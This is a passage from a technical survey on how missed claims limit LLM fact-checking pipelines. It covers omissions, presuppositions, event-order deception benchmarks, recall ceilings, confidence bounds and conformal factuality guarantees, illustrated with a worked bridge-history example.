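There is also evidence that omissions can be rare. *VetScore* (2026), a fact-checking method for veterinary answers, reports a manual check of 120 text segments and the claims extracted from them. The check looked for omissions and found none. Eleven segments had other problems, including five slight changes of meaning and three incomplete splits. Correcting the claim lists for these segments by hand changed their scores by 0.07 on average.

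With no omissions in 120 segments, the true omission rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, which is much lower than the 16.7% in *WiCE*. The two studies used different extractors and texts, so neither figure is a general omission rate.

### Claims that an answer takes for granted

The last sentence of the bridge answer, "After it reopened in 1958, ferry traffic stopped", is mainly about the ferries. It takes the reopening for granted instead of asserting it, and linguists call such information a presupposition. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) describes a standard test, which is whether the information survives when someone negates the sentence or turns it into a question. "Did ferry traffic stop after it reopened in 1958?" still conveys that the bridge reopened that year.

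Many words and constructions can introduce a presupposition. Sieker and colleagues' list includes time clauses like the one about the bridge, possessives, and verbs such as "regret" and "stop". The word "reopened" also presupposes an earlier closure.

Presuppositions matter for fact-checking because readers tend not to scrutinize them. Sieker and colleagues cite experiments in which people processed presupposed information faster and less thoroughly, and research that found it was often more persuasive than direct assertion. When they asked models questions containing false presuppositions, GPT-4o rejected the presuppositions 84% of the time. Extraction is a different task, so this result makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that extractors overlook presupposed claims. Metropolitansky and Larson don't score coverage of presupposed claims separately.

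Some extractors are instructed to cover presuppositions. Claimify's prompt includes the example "The partnership between Company X and Company Y illustrates the power of innovation", for which the correct output is the presupposed claim that a partnership exists. But this is an easy case, because the rest of the sentence is unverifiable, so the partnership is the only claim to extract. With the bridge sentence, an extractor can return only the statement about the ferries and miss the presupposition.

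The suggestion that the reopening ended the ferry traffic is an implicature, something a reader infers from a writer's phrasing even though the words don't entail it. The writer could deny it without contradicting the sentence, whereas adding "but the bridge never reopened" would contradict it.

An extractor that follows the entailment rule can therefore list the reopening, and even the earlier closure, but must leave out the implicature. *FactReasoner* explicitly forbids extracting anything beyond what the text states. This restriction is sensible, because errors in an extractor's own inferences may otherwise be counted against the answer. But it also keeps the verifier from checking a claim most readers would infer.

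Splitting an answer into claims can remove a causal link that the answer states. In Metropolitansky and Larson's data, one answer explained that gene therapy is meant to treat genetic diseases by supplying the affected cells or tissues with corrected copies of the faulty genes. One extractor produced six claims from it, including that gene therapy treats genetic diseases, that it delivers corrected genes and that it targets affected cells. It produced no claim that gene therapy treats the diseases by delivering the genes.

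GPT-4o, which was judging coverage, still marked the original statement as covered. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 806 such judgments and disagreed with 25. In 24 of those, GPT-4o had counted missing content as covered, and one of the main reasons was that it ignored relationships between claims. Automatic coverage scores may therefore slightly understate the loss of causal links.

Some formats keep these links. TriQua's qualifiers can record cause and sequence as well as time and place, so Liu and colleagues' extractor can represent the links that words like "by" and "because" express.

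### True events in a misleading order

A text can also mislead through the order in which it presents true events. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) illustrates this with a story about a couple, Amy and Mike. In the true version, Mike is violent, the couple break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The altered version contains only true events but puts the outing with John first, which makes it seem to have provoked the violence.

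They built a benchmark of such texts, called MontageLie, from 1,303 source documents with summaries. About half the documents are transcripts of television series, and the rest are literary texts. The documents average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260.

GPT-4o-mini first broke each summary into a chronological list of events. A program then shuffled the list by a controlled amount:

shuffle degree = pairs of events in the wrong order / (n(n − 1)/2)

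Here n is the number of events, and the denominator is the number of possible pairs. The degree is 0 when the events keep their original order and 1 when that order is completely reversed. Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events gives a degree of 0.1.

Each summary has four altered versions, and the smallest changes are the hardest to detect. The degree of change is 0.80 to 0.90 in the "easy" version, 0.55 to 0.65 in "medium", 0.30 to 0.40 in "hard", and 0.05 to 0.15 in "extreme".

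GPT-4o-mini then wrote each altered story. It received one event at a time and was told that each event happened after everything already in the text. When it received the whole shuffled list at once, it often failed to keep the new order.

Two annotators checked 200 of the altered texts. At every level, at least 96% differed in meaning from the original summary, and at least 98% kept the events intact. Zheng and colleagues also paraphrased the true and altered texts with devices such as flashbacks, to test whether unusual storytelling alone would change the scores, and found that it made little difference.

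They tested 17 existing checkers, each of which scored a text against its source document. Ten were language models that were given both texts in full. Three were versions of ROUGE, which measures word overlap. AlignScore and two versions of SummaC scored the text sentence by sentence, and FActScore scored it claim by claim. The results are AUC scores, which give the percent chance that a checker rates a random true summary above a random altered one. Guessing would score 50.

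| Checker | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| AlignScore, by sentence | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| SummaC-Conv, by sentence | 56.54 | 56.02 | 55.17 | 55.68 | 55.85 |
| SummaC-ZS, by sentence | 51.13 | 51.69 | 51.96 | 51.70 | 51.62 |
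| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini, by claim | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |

The ROUGE versions averaged about 54, and the other eight language models between 49.66 and 60.67.

GPT-4o-mini did much better when it read the whole text than when it judged the claims separately for FActScore. FActScore fails because its method gives a high score to any text whose separate claims are all true. Finding every claim in the altered story wouldn't help unless the list also recorded the order of events.

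Reading the whole text isn't a complete solution either, at least with these models from 2024 and 2025. Current models would probably do better. The benchmark also consists of machine-written stories in English, and human deception may look different.

Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, adds a check on order. It divides the claims into events and descriptions and verifies each one. It then sorts the correct events twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the text:

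DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

E is the share of event claims that are correct, and D is the share of description claims that are correct. O is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two orders, and α is the proportion of all claims that describe events. If a text has eight event claims and two descriptions, all correct, but a quarter of the event pairs are in the wrong order, it scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, while its FActScore would be perfect.

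With GPT-4o-mini, DoveScore averaged 65.25 on MontageLie, almost 15 points above FActScore but only one point above the same model reading the whole text. At the extreme level, DoveScore scored 57.87, slightly below the whole-text reading.

### What should count as a claim

Researchers disagree about which claims an extractor should list, and therefore about which ones it has missed. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) describes the definition of an atomic claim as long disputed. It defines an atomic claim as one that is indivisible, faithful to the original meaning and possible to judge without context. These requirements conflict in practice, because shorter claims tend to lose more context.

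The case for a narrow definition is that it keeps out statements that aren't worth a web search, such as that a bridge is beautiful. Song and colleagues criticise FActScore and SAFE for assuming that every claim is verifiable, and *Mind the Gap* reports that without a list of exclusions its extractor picks up subjective statements.

A broad definition of a claim covers more of what readers take away. *VeriFact* (2025), a system for checking machine-written clinical text against patient records, counts hypotheses in the text as claims. That makes sense because a suspected diagnosis can affect treatment before anyone confirms it.

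Whether to extract a narrow or broad list of claims should depend on how the verdicts will be used. A narrow list may be good enough for ranking models, since the same rules apply to all of them. A broad list is safer for an annotated answer, where readers see the original prose with verdicts attached. The pipeline can then mark uncheckable claims as uncheckable instead of leaving them unmarked.

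Even people working from the same written guidelines disagree about what a claim is. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators, one of them an author of the paper, decide whether each sentence in the Copilot answers contained at least one factual claim. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.44 in the first practice round, 0.54 in the second and 0.72 in the final round, with a discussion of disagreements after each practice round.

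Each practice round covered only nine answers, so the early figures are rough, but the improvement suggests that a small group can learn to apply a shared convention. For the 82% of final-round sentences where both annotators were confident, alpha was 0.86, so much of the disagreement concerned sentences that the annotators were unsure about. They were only answering a yes-or-no question about each sentence, and agreeing on a full list of claims is probably harder.

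The definition also changes the measured recall. Suppose an extractor returns five of the eight Harlow Bridge claims and omits Finch's profession, the reopening and the hedged statement about the cost. Its recall is 5/8, or 62.5%. If the definition excludes hedged statements, the answer contains only seven claims, and the same list has a recall of 5/7, or about 71%.

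## Why missed claims limit what a pipeline can guarantee

In an annotated answer, a false claim that the extractor missed carries no warning. A better verifier makes no difference, because the claim never reaches it. (A rebuilt answer escapes part of this problem, since it contains only claims that passed the check.)

### The most that a verifier can catch

Suppose a set of answers contains 100 false claims. If the extractor lists 80 of them and the verifier catches 72 of those 80, the pipeline catches 72% of the false claims. In general:

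share of false claims caught = r × d

Here r is false-claim recall (0.8 in the example) and d is the share of the listed false claims that the verifier catches (0.9). Even a perfect verifier, with d = 1, can only raise the total to r. The formula holds even if the extractor and the verifier tend to fail on the same kinds of claim, because d is measured only on the claims that reached the verifier. If a verifier also searched the answer for unlisted claims, it would be doing part of the extraction, and any false claims it found would count towards r.

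Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, provide a realistic value for d. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people had marked every passage that the source documents didn't support. Their verifier flagged 1,035 of the 1,206 listed claims that overlapped with a marked passage, or 85.8%. If unsupported claims are treated as false, this verifier would catch 75% of all false claims with an extractor recall of 0.876, which Metropolitansky and Larson measured for Claimify, and 48% with a recall of 0.561, which they measured for VERISCORE. These recall figures count all claims, not only false ones, so using them for r is an assumption.

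Making the verifier stricter helps only a little. Mulakkayala and colleagues' verifier estimates the probability that the source supports a claim, and flags the claim if that probability is below 0.5. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 would increase d, the share of extracted false claims that the verifier flags, to 91.0%, but two thirds of the flags would be false alarms. With an extraction recall of 0.876, the pipeline would catch 80% of all false claims instead of 75%. Even a verifier that flagged every extracted claim would catch only 87.6%.

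Each additional filter adds a factor to the product. Mulakkayala and colleagues first ran a detector on whole answers and split only the flagged ones into claims. The detector flagged 740 of the 943 answers that contained unsupported passages, or 78.5%, so the errors in the other 203 never reached the verifier. If false claims were spread evenly over the faulty answers, a pipeline with this detector, an extractor recall of 0.876 and this verifier would catch 0.785 × 0.876 × 0.858, or about 59%, of the false claims.

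A better verifier still helps within the limit set by extraction recall. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the claims in research papers against the literature, the derivations and sometimes the code. The paper compares this system with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The two extracted claims about equally well, but FactReview identified 76.4% of the problematic claims and Codex identified 70.6%.

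Human review of the list has the same limit. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates reviewers correcting a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts that a language model had extracted from documents. Annotators had recorded 17,284 facts in the documents. Claude Sonnet 5, which had the highest recall of the models tested, returned about 8,400 facts, many of them wrong. Even if reviewers turned every wrong entry into a different correct fact, the graph would contain less than half of what the annotators recorded. The task requires models to fit facts into 96 fixed relations, so its low recall is a poor guide to recall in claim extraction, but in both cases reviewers can only correct what is on the list.

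The ceiling applies to claims, and flagging a faulty answer is easier than finding every error in it. HallDetect flags a whole answer if the evidence against any one claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it. When Oukelmoun and colleagues tested it on news summaries, it flagged between 96% and 100% of the unfaithful ones, depending on the model that extracted the claims. Extraction may still have missed many claims, because catching one false claim is enough to flag a summary that contains several. Between 36% and 42% of the flagged summaries were faithful, so the system may have flagged some unfaithful summaries for the wrong reason.

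### Answers with more than one false claim

Suppose an answer contains two false claims and the verifier is perfect. If the extractor has recall r and misses claims independently, it lists both with probability r², so the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − r². This is about 0.23 at a recall of 0.876 and 0.69 at a recall of 0.561. With five false claims, the figures rise to 0.48 and 0.94.

In practice, misses are unlikely to be independent. An extractor that drops a whole sentence loses every claim in it, and one that stops after ten claims loses everything that follows. The table shows how this affects an answer with two false claims:

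| How the extractor misses claims | At least one escapes (r = 0.876) | Both escape (r = 0.876) | At least one escapes (r = 0.561) | Both escape (r = 0.561) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never both in the same answer | 25% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Independently | 23% | 1.5% | 69% | 19% |
| Always both or neither | 12% | 12% | 44% | 44% |

The average number of unmarked false claims per answer is the same in every row, about 0.25 at the higher recall and 0.88 at the lower. When misses cluster, fewer answers contain unmarked false claims, but those answers contain more of them. A developer who assumes that misses are independent will therefore overestimate how many answers are affected and underestimate how many false claims the worst ones contain.

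Some evidence suggests that misses cluster by position in a text. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), three language models were asked to identify which sentences of scientific papers contained claims. The most conservative, a Qwen model, found 76% of the claims in the results and later sections but only 42% of those in abstracts and conclusions. At that rate, two false claims in an abstract would each have a 58% chance of being missed, which the model's average recall would not show.

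### How much of the whole answer could be false

Developers often report the share of claims on the extracted list that are false instead of the share of false claims they caught. This figure covers only the list, so the share of false claims in the whole answer could fall anywhere within a range. Let R be the extractor's recall over all claims, true and false, and let e be the share of listed claims that are false. Assume for now that the verifier is perfect and that the list is faithful, meaning the answer makes every claim on it.

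Take a set of answers with 1,000 claims, a recall of 0.876 and an error rate of 5% on the list. The extractor lists 876 claims, of which about 44 are false. Another 124 claims are unlisted. If all of those are true, 44 of the 1,000 claims are false, and if none of them are, 168 are. In general:

lowest possible false share = R × e

highest possible false share = R × e + (1 − R)

In the example, the range is 4.4% to 16.8%. At a recall of 0.561, it would be 2.8% to 46.7%. In the Harlow Bridge answer, the extractor listed six of eight claims. If a newly found ledger showed that another bridge in the county had cost more, one of those six would be false. Between one and three of all eight would then be false, depending on the two claims the extractor missed.

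The width of the range is always 1 − R, the share of claims that the pipeline never checked. Better evidence or a better verifier makes e more accurate but can't narrow the range. At a recall of 0.876, 12.4% of the claims could be false even if every listed claim is true. The upper end is extreme, since a model rarely gets every missed claim wrong. But arguing for a lower figure requires evidence about the missed claims, which the list doesn't contain.

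In practice, extracted claims do not always match the answer. In a study of SAFE's extractor that led to *VeriFact* (unrelated to the clinical system of the same name mentioned earlier), four annotators examined 451 claims extracted from answers to 14 questions and found that 12.68% were incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims lacked a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extractor left out the condition. If a verifier rejects such a claim, e includes an error that the answer never made, and the true share of false claims could be below the lower bound. Silent corrections instead make e too low.

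Checking the verifier doesn't reveal anything about unlisted claims either. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert reviewed 100 claims that the pipeline had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five errors. One error raised a treatment recommendation from Class IIa to the stronger Class I. The sample deliberately included claims that a second model had disputed, and 27.3% of these were wrong, compared with 2.2% of claims picked at random. After adjusting for this, an estimated 3.2% of the pipeline's 14,274 accepted claims are wrong, or about 450, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%.

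This is useful evidence about the listed claims, and it suggests that reviewers should first check those on which two models disagree. The models can't disagree about unlisted claims, because neither model judges them. If this pipeline's extractor had a recall of 0.876, it would have left at least 2,000 more claims unchecked, over four times the estimated number of errors among the accepted claims.

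Counting errors over many answers doesn't solve the problem. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) analyses a similar situation in manufacturing. If items have an average of λ defects and an inspector finds each defect with probability p, the inspector reports an average of λ × p defects per item. An average of one reported defect per item could mean one actual defect and a perfect inspector, or two defects and an inspector who misses half. More counts from the same inspector give a more precise estimate of λ × p, but they can't determine λ or p separately.

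A pipeline that catches one false claim per answer leaves the same ambiguity. A developer who knows from a separate test that r × d is 0.5 can estimate two false claims per answer. The pipeline's output alone isn't enough to make that estimate.

### Recall over false claims and recall over all claims

The ceiling depends on false-claim recall, but most published figures are for recall over all claims. The two are equal only if the missed claims are false as often as the listed ones. If u is the share of missed claims that are false, then:

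r = (R × e) / (R × e + (1 − R) × u)

When overall recall is 0.876 and 5% of the listed claims are false, recall on false claims depends on how many of the missed claims are false. It is 0.876 if 5% of them are, 0.78 if 10% are, and 0.93 if 2.5% are.

False-claim recall is probably lower than overall recall, for several reasons. Silent corrections affect only false claims, and some prompts leave out hedged claims that no reputable source has made. Recall also varies with the type of claim. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) tests how well five models extract the claims that companies made when they went public. GPT-6 Luna's recall ranged from 45% to 80% across five categories, and every model did worst on the same category. Suppose 90% of claims belong to a type with 80% recall and the other 10% to a type with 45% recall. Overall recall is then 76.5%. If half of the false claims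 belong to the harder type, false-claim recall is 62.5%.

False-claim recall could also be higher than overall recall. When models invent something, it is often a specific name, date or figure, which an extractor can easily recognise as checkable. Many of the claims extractors miss are general statements or background details that are nearly always right, such as the profession of a well-known engineer. If the answer repeats a false claim, the extractor also has more than one chance to list it.

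No published study seems to report extractor recall separately for true and false claims. FactReview comes closest, in which Yue and colleagues had people label claims from 300 papers as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified. The system identified 76.4% of the flawed or questioned claims as having a problem and 77.6% of the supported claims as supported. These rates are almost the same, but each combines extraction with verification, so extractor recall could still differ between true and false claims.

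The counts give a rough lower bound on the extractor's recall for problematic claims. Of the 3,050 flawed or questioned claims, FactReview flagged 2,330 and wrongly accepted 207. The remaining 513 ended up as "unverified", a label that Yue and colleagues also give to any claim the system never extracted. The extractor therefore missed at most 513 of the problematic claims, so its recall for them was at least 83%. In a separate comparison on 36 papers, it found 88.1% of all the claims that either people or the system had listed, though its recall for false claims could be higher or lower than that. Both figures may be too high, because the reference lists were partly based on claims that FactReview itself had extracted and omit any claim that both people and the system missed.

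Researchers could measure false-claim recall directly by running an extractor on texts in which people have already marked the errors and counting how many of those errors appear in its list of claims. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) could supply the texts, since it contains 10,066 passages marked as hallucinated, meaning unsupported or wrong. The labels would need checking first. An automatic detector missed 2,524 of the passages, and GPT-5.4 classified 64% of these misses as mistakes by the human labellers. If that is right, about 1,600 of the marked passages are not hallucinations, and a count of "false" claims based on them would include many true ones.

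### Confidence bounds on recall

A measured recall is an estimate. Suppose people find 100 false claims in a sample of answers, and the extractor lists 88 of them. The best estimate of r is 0.88, but an extractor with a lower recall could have done as well by luck. A guarantee should therefore use a lower confidence bound on r. At 95% confidence, this bound is the recall at which an extractor would list 88 or more of the 100 claims only 5% of the time, which is about 0.81. If the extractor had listed 880 out of 1,000, the bound would be 0.86.

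*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) discusses the same problem for document searches, such as those lawyers carry out before a civil trial. Exact confidence intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level, while approximate ones may reach that level only on average. An exact bound is therefore safer for a guarantee. Only a lower bound is needed, since recall higher than promised does no harm.

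The verifier's d also needs a lower bound, which is about 0.84 for Mulakkayala and colleagues' result of 1,035 out of 1,206. Multiplying this by the extractor's lower bound of 0.81 gives 0.68, compared with 0.76 from the two best estimates. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too high, so the developer can claim with at least 90% confidence that the pipeline catches at least 68% of false claims. This assumes that future answers resemble the ones in both samples.

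A test in which the extractor misses nothing still leaves room for misses. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent checks is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives approximately:

highest plausible miss rate = 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 checks without a miss, the miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, and after 300 checks, about 1%. The 2.5% limit given earlier for VetScore's 120 text segments comes from the same rule.

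*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) applies this reasoning to an extractor for medical consultations. A clinician checked ten extracted facts and agreed that the quotation cited by the extractor supported each one. This rules out an extractor whose quotations support its facts less than about 70% of the time, but one that is right 90% of the time could easily pass. The ten facts all came from the extractor's own output, so the test measured precision and set no bound on recall.

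For false-claim recall, n counts only false claims, so testing takes a lot of work. If 5% of claims are false, people have to check about 6,000 claims to find the 300 false ones needed to promise a miss rate of 1% or less. The checks must also be independent. Three hundred false claims from 30 long answers are weaker evidence than 300 from separate answers, because one dropped paragraph can remove ten claims at once.

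### Are the missed claims trivial?

These limits give every claim equal weight, but the claims an extractor misses may be mostly trivial, such as the claim that Ada Finch was an engineer. If so, a pipeline with a recall of 0.876 may still catch nearly every error that matters.

Importance weighting makes the objection testable. Jafari and colleagues use it to measure answer completeness. A language model rates each reference fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them into a weight. The same idea works for extraction:

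weighted false-claim recall = weight of the listed false claims / weight of all false claims

Weighted recall depends on how important the missed false claims are compared with the listed ones. At an unweighted recall of 0.876, the weighted recall is 0.99 if the missed claims have on average a tenth of the listed claims' weight, and 0.78 if they have twice the weight. Whether weighting makes an extractor look better or worse is therefore an empirical question.

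The evidence is mixed on whether important errors and claims are easier to catch. FactReview identified 82.1% of the problems in claims that directly supported a paper's main contribution, compared with 76.4% of problems overall. It still missed 18% of the problems in these core claims. On the scientific papers in the argument-mining study, however, the Qwen model had its lowest recall in abstracts and conclusions, where scientists usually put their main claims.

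The annotators who examined SAFE's output also found important omissions. On average, the extractor listed 24.5 claims per answer but missed 1.24 statements about causes, conditions or the order of events. The annotators looked only for these types of omission, so their count doesn't show whether most missed claims are important.

The usefulness of weighted recall also depends on the weights. Relevance and centrality suit judging whether an answer covers its topic, but they can be poor measures of how much harm an error would do. In an answer about the history of a medicine, a wrong dose mentioned in passing would score low on both, yet it could be the most dangerous mistake in the text. For safety, it would be better to weight claims by the harm they could cause if a reader believed them, and to set the weights before looking at the extractor's list.

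The ceiling also applies within any group of claims a developer considers serious. If the extractor lists 90% of the false claims about doses, no verifier can catch more than 90% of them, even if the extractor lists every other claim.

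## Statistical guarantees that filter claims

A pipeline can also use its claim list to filter what the reader sees. Conformal factuality removes the least certain claims from an answer, so that everything left is true with a chosen probability, such as 80%. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted it from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns confidence scores into guarantees by comparing them with labelled examples. The guarantee holds even if the scores are inaccurate. But missed claims affect the guarantee differently depending on whether the reader gets a new text or the original prose.

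### From scores to a threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto first used GPT-4 as an extractor, prompting it to break each answer into small, independent claims. A scorer then rates how likely each claim is to be true. Their most promising scorer had GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and checked how often the new answers repeated the claim.

Suppose the six listed claims about the Harlow Bridge score as follows, and that the claim about the most expensive bridge is false:

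| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Ada Finch designed the bridge | 5 |
| It opened in 1931 | 5 |
| Ferry traffic stopped after it reopened | 4 |
| The work took four years | 3 |
| Its cost made it the most expensive in the county | 2 |
| It probably cost about £2 million | 1 |

If the pipeline keeps only claims that score 3 or more, four true claims remain. With a threshold of 2, it also keeps the false claim. A threshold is safe for an answer if it and every higher threshold leave only true claims, so the lowest safe whole-number threshold here is 3. That threshold also removes the claim about the £2 million, which may well be true.

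To choose one threshold for all future answers, the developer has people label the claims in n calibration answers and finds the lowest safe threshold for each. The developer then sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position k:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here α is the error rate the developer will tolerate. With 50 calibration answers and α = 0.2, the formula gives 40.8, which rounds up to 41, so the pipeline applies the 41st-lowest threshold to every new answer. It drops the claims that score below that threshold, and a language model called the merger writes up the rest as prose.

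Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem guarantees that:

probability that the final text is entirely true ≥ 1 − α

Text counts as "true" if a chosen reference, such as Wikipedia, entails it. The theorem requires the calibration answers and the new answer to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Random draws from the same source meet this condition. If the 50 calibration answers and the new answer are ranked by their lowest safe thresholds, the new answer is then equally likely to take any of the 51 places. Its lowest safe threshold is at or below the 41st of the other 50 with probability 41/51, or about 80.4%, and whenever it is, the chosen threshold is safe for the new answer.

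The 80% is an average over questions, so answers about obscure people could be entirely true much less often than answers about famous ones. Later variants address this. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Cherian and colleagues extended the guarantee in 2024 to hold across different groups of prompts. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the threshold to the prompt, but its guarantee is still an average.

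The 80% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a single set can give a threshold that is too low. Mohri and Hashimoto randomly split their data in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other, and the measured factuality had a standard deviation of about 0.09. Most of that variation is probably due to the small test sets, because with 25 test answers and an 80% target, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.08.

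### Results from 2024

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 inputs from each of three datasets by hand, after finding extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. By their count, about 25–30% of GPT-4's biographies were entirely factual. Filtering raised this share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. The share rose from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and from 75% to 95% on competition mathematics problems.

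These figures describe GPT-4 at the start of 2024, and current models make far fewer errors in biographies. The results still show that a small labelled sample can be enough to meet a target on similar questions. Filtering can also remove information that readers need. GPT-4's original answer about "John Estes" listed four people of that name and asked for more information. The filtered answer described only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes, so a reader who wanted one of the others would not learn that the name was ambiguous.

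### Rebuilt answers and annotated answers

Mohri and Hashimoto's pipeline rebuilds the answer using only the claims that passed the check. A claim that the extractor missed can't appear in the rebuilt answer unless the merging step adds it back. For example, if the extractor misses the claim that the Harlow Bridge reopened in 1958, the rebuilt answer leaves out that date. This removes an error if the bridge reopened in 1961, but the reader loses a correct date if 1958 is right.

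Poor recall therefore costs content:

share of true claims that reach the reader = recall over true claims × share of listed true claims kept

If an extractor lists 87.6% of the true claims and the filter keeps half of those, about 44% of the true claims reach the reader. Studies of conformal factuality normally report only the share of listed claims that the filter keeps, 50% in this example, which makes the rebuilt answer look more complete than it is.

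In an annotated answer, warnings mark the claims that scored below the threshold, but the false date of 1958 stays unmarked because the extractor missed it. The date also stays in the text if the pipeline deletes the low-scoring claims instead, as does everything else the extractor missed.

Let m be the share of answers that contain at least one missed false claim. If each warning covers only the claim it belongs to, then:

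1 − α − m ≤ probability that all unmarked statements are true ≤ 1 − m

With a 90% target and m = 0.12, the probability could be as low as 78%, and no threshold can raise it above 88%. This upper bound is the whole-answer equivalent of the r × d limit on catching false claims. Marking whole sentences helps a little, since a warning may then cover a missed claim in the same sentence.

For these reasons, a rebuilt answer is better if the priority is to avoid false statements. An annotated answer keeps the writer's explanations and qualifications, but a developer can't assume that the list's 90% guarantee applies to it.

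### Mergers that add claims

An answer rebuilt from extracted claims leaves out the claims that extraction missed only if the merging step is faithful. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that it is (Assumption 5.1), meaning that the reference entails the merged text exactly when it entails every claim merged into it. The merging step must therefore not add anything that could be false or drop a false claim it was given.

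The assumption greatly reduces the work of labelling, because people can label each claim once and the lowest safe threshold follows from those labels. For the Harlow Bridge, they label six claims. Without the assumption, they would have to read a separate merged text for each possible threshold, up to six in total.

A language model can break the assumption without stating any new date or name. Given the claims that the work took four years and that the bridge cost about £2 million, it might write that the bridge cost so much because the work took four years. That explanation could be false even if both claims are true. Mohri and Hashimoto's prompt for Natural Questions tells the model not to add information or reasoning when it merges claims, but a prompt can't ensure that the model obeys.

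In one of their published examples, the merger added a step even though its prompt prohibited additional steps. The problem asked for i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, and GPT-4 had worked out the middle term incorrectly. The filter removed that step. The merger then substituted the two remaining results into the sum. The resulting equation is correct, but it wasn't in the original answer and nobody had labelled it.

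Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, also object that using a language model to repair a filtered answer brings back the risk of invented claims. A developer can avoid this risk by showing the surviving claims as a plain list, which reads badly but contains only checked claims.

### Labelling the list or labelling the text

Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem applies to the final text, whatever process produced it. If a developer labels the extracted claims but shows readers the original prose, the guarantee does not cover claims the extractor missed.

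Labelling only the extracted claims can make a worse extractor look better. In the Harlow Bridge example, if the extractor had missed the false claim about the most expensive bridge, all the listed claims would have been true and any threshold would have been safe. Enough such answers in the calibration set lower the threshold for all answers, and the filter then appears to keep more claims at the same reliability.

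Alternatively, labellers can read the text exactly as a reader would see it, including any warnings, and judge whether every unmarked statement is true. False claims that extraction missed then count as errors, as do false claims added during merging, so the calibrated error rate includes both kinds of failure.

The theorem requires a threshold so high that the output contains no claims. Annotated answers don't meet this requirement, because raising the threshold puts warnings on more of the listed claims but never on the missed ones. An answer with a missed false claim therefore has no safe threshold. The developer can solve this by adding a top setting at which the pipeline withholds the entire answer.

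That setting shows the effect of poor recall. With 50 calibration answers and an 80% target, the developer uses the 41st-lowest threshold. If claim extraction misses a false claim in ten of the 50 answers, the lowest safe threshold for those ten is "withhold", so they rank 41st to 50th. The developer's threshold is then "withhold" too, and the pipeline must withhold every future answer. Five such answers are enough to cause this at a 90% target, and two are enough at 95%.

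A pipeline that could tell which answers probably contain a missed false claim would only need to withhold those. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum for a guarantee about the answers actually shown:

share of answers withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

Here μ is the share of answers with an error before any are withheld, and α is the share allowed among those shown. Kotte's experiments use structured tasks, such as extracting names, but the formula also applies to annotated answers that people judge as right or wrong. If 20% of annotated answers contain an unmarked false claim and the target is 10%, the pipeline must withhold at least 11% of answers. It can reach that minimum only if every answer it withholds has an error. A scorer that sees only the claim list would struggle to pick out those answers, because the list lacks the evidence of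 the error.

Labelling the text also makes the guarantee depend on what the labellers notice. If they miss the false date in "After it reopened in 1958", the calibration counts the answer as true. Even judging claims one at a time is difficult. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two graduate students label the same 200 claims from biographies, and the students agreed on 73.0%. The model gpt-5-nano agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77.0%, so Chen and colleagues used it as their labeller. An extractor had already found these claims, and noticing a false one in the middle of a paragraph is probably harder.

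An automatic labeller doesn't necessarily solve this. If it starts by extracting claims from the text, it can miss the same claims as the pipeline, and it judges its own list of claims rather than the full text. At least some of the labels for annotated answers should come from people who read the answer before seeing any list of claims.

### Why an empty answer counts as true

Conformal factuality counts an answer with no claims left as entirely true, because an empty list contains no false claims. The theorem also needs this convention, since without it some answers would have no safe threshold. When no claims survive, Mohri and Hashimoto's merging step returns a message saying there isn't enough information, and in one example about an athlete, the message suggested using a search engine.

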